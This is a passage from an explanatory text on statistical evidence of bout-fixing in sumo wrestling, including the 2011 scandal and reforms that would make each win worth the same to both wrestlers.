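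Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean, meaning that they refused to fix bouts. When two of the wrestlers named as corrupt met and one needed the win, that wrestler won 26 percentage points more often than usual. When either wrestler had been named as clean, the one who needed the win showed no statistically significant increase in win rate. The wrestlers named as clean gained just as much from an eighth win, so extra effort should have raised their win rate too. However, the two former wrestlers may have judged who was corrupt partly from suspicious results, which would exaggerate the contrast.

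Wrestlers in the lower divisions fight seven bouts per tournament, and the fourth win brings an especially large rise in rank. Hori and Iwamoto found that when a wrestler needed that win and his opponent didn't, he won no more often than expected. If a large reward for one win were enough to raise a wrestler's chances, the same pattern should have appeared there. Lower-division wrestlers have little money to buy wins and rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they have fewer ways to compensate an opponent for losing.

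Some of Duggan and Levitt's other evidence is weaker. The excess vanished when the opponent was in contention for a prize, but such an opponent would also try harder in an honest bout. The effect of press coverage is hard to explain by extra effort from the wrestler on 7–7, but it could mean that opponents who had been easing off without any agreement stopped when they might come under suspicion.

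Wrestlers who meet often should find it easier to enforce a bargain, because each can punish the other for breaking it. Duggan and Levitt reported in the abstract of their earlier working paper that the wrestler who needed the win did better against frequent opponents. In the published version, the estimated effect is slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Together, the rematches and the differences between wrestlers make effort alone an unlikely explanation. The results can't show whether wrestlers agreed on terms or merely understood that a favour would be returned.

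### The 2011 scandal and later results

Direct evidence of agreements emerged in February 2011. Police investigating illegal betting on baseball found text messages on wrestlers' phones about fixing bouts. The World (2016) reports that match-fixing was not itself illegal and that there was no evidence of betting on the fixed bouts. The Japan Sumo Association cancelled its March tournament and punished 23 people, most of them wrestlers whom it told to retire. A court later cleared one wrestler, and the association reinstated him.

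Hori and Iwamoto used the punishments to check the statistical evidence. They studied the last three days of tournaments from March 2000 to January 2011, excluding the highest-ranked wrestlers. In bouts between two wrestlers whom the association later punished, the one who needed the win won about 20 percentage points more often than expected. In bouts between two unpunished wrestlers, the excess was about 4.5 percentage points. Both groups had the same rewards for an eighth win, and the association identified the punished wrestlers through its investigation, not from their win rates. The smaller excess among unpunished wrestlers could reflect undetected fixing or honest effort.

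They also tracked how the last-day excess changed over time for the same ranks.

| Period | Excess wins on the last day, percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27.2 | 2.3 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| May 2011 to July 2012 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

Hori and Iwamoto conclude that statistically detectable fixing almost disappeared after the scandal. But the last period covers only eight tournaments, and its margin of error is wide enough to include both no excess and the excess of the previous decade. They also accept that wrestlers might have found subtler ways to fix bouts. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* shows that colluders can defeat this kind of test with more sophisticated coordination.

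Match fixing may have declined after 2000 because the eight-win cutoff mattered less. Dietl, Lang and Werner (2010) found that the special value of the eighth win disappeared between 2000 and 2003, then returned. Evidence of fixing weakened after January 2000 and reappeared from 2003 to 2006. The bargaining model predicts this pattern, but the lull also followed the press coverage of 1999 and 2000, which may have discouraged wrestlers from fixing bouts. Hori and Iwamoto doubt that the value of the eighth win changed enough to explain the lull.

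### Making every win worth the same

The wrestlers can profit from a trade because the cutoff makes the same win worth different amounts to them. Removing the incentive to trade requires an extra win to be worth the same to both wrestlers, just as honesty from a single forecaster requires an extra point to be worth the same whether or not the event happens.

A payoff proportional to wins meets this condition. Under the existing system, going from no wins to 15 is worth about 53 places, with 11 for the eighth win and three for each of the others. Spread evenly, that is about 3.5 places per win. If the wrestler on 8–6 then lost on purpose, he would give up 1.75 places on average and his opponent would gain 1.75, so they would have no joint gain to share. Even a small risk of punishment would make the deal a bad one, unless both wrestlers mainly wanted to avoid injury.

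The reform would have to extend to pay, since equal steps in rank don't guarantee equal steps in salary. A wrestler at risk of dropping out of the top two divisions would still value a win more than a wrestler safely in the middle would, and could offer to buy it. Prizes, such as the $100,000 that went to the tournament champion, create similar differences. In *Are yokozuna sacred?*, Hori and Iwamoto report evidence that grand champions, the highest-ranked wrestlers, also took part in fixing. Grand champions normally win far more than eight bouts, so removing the jump at the eighth win probably wouldn't stop them from fixing bouts.

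Organisers can keep the cutoff and use the schedule to prevent trades. In the lower divisions, most bouts are between wrestlers with the same record, so a decisive win is usually worth the same to both. Tachiai's *All's Well That Ends Well*, a post on a sumo news site, describes a top-division tournament in which six wrestlers reached the last day on 7–7 and the schedulers paired them with one another. This works only for wrestlers whose records match, and it doesn't prevent trades earlier in the tournament.

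Two sides with equal stakes can still collude if one result lets both pass. *Tournament schedules and incentives in a double round-robin tournament with four teams* (2022) describes a match at the 1982 football World Cup in which a 1–0 score let both West Germany and Austria advance to the next round, so neither team had a reason to keep attacking at that score.

Cooperation between people facing a cutoff can also be useful. If Ana and Ben each need only a Brier score below a fixed pass mark, Ana loses nothing by giving Ben evidence that improves his forecast, unlike in an ELF contest. Forecasters can all become more accurate, whereas sumo wrestlers can't all win more bouts because each win is another wrestler's loss.

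Duggan and Levitt suggest that sumo authorities may have kept the cutoff because it makes otherwise unimportant bouts on the final days exciting. Fans care about a 7–7 wrestler's last bout because it decides whether he gets his eighth win, which is also why he might want to fix it.
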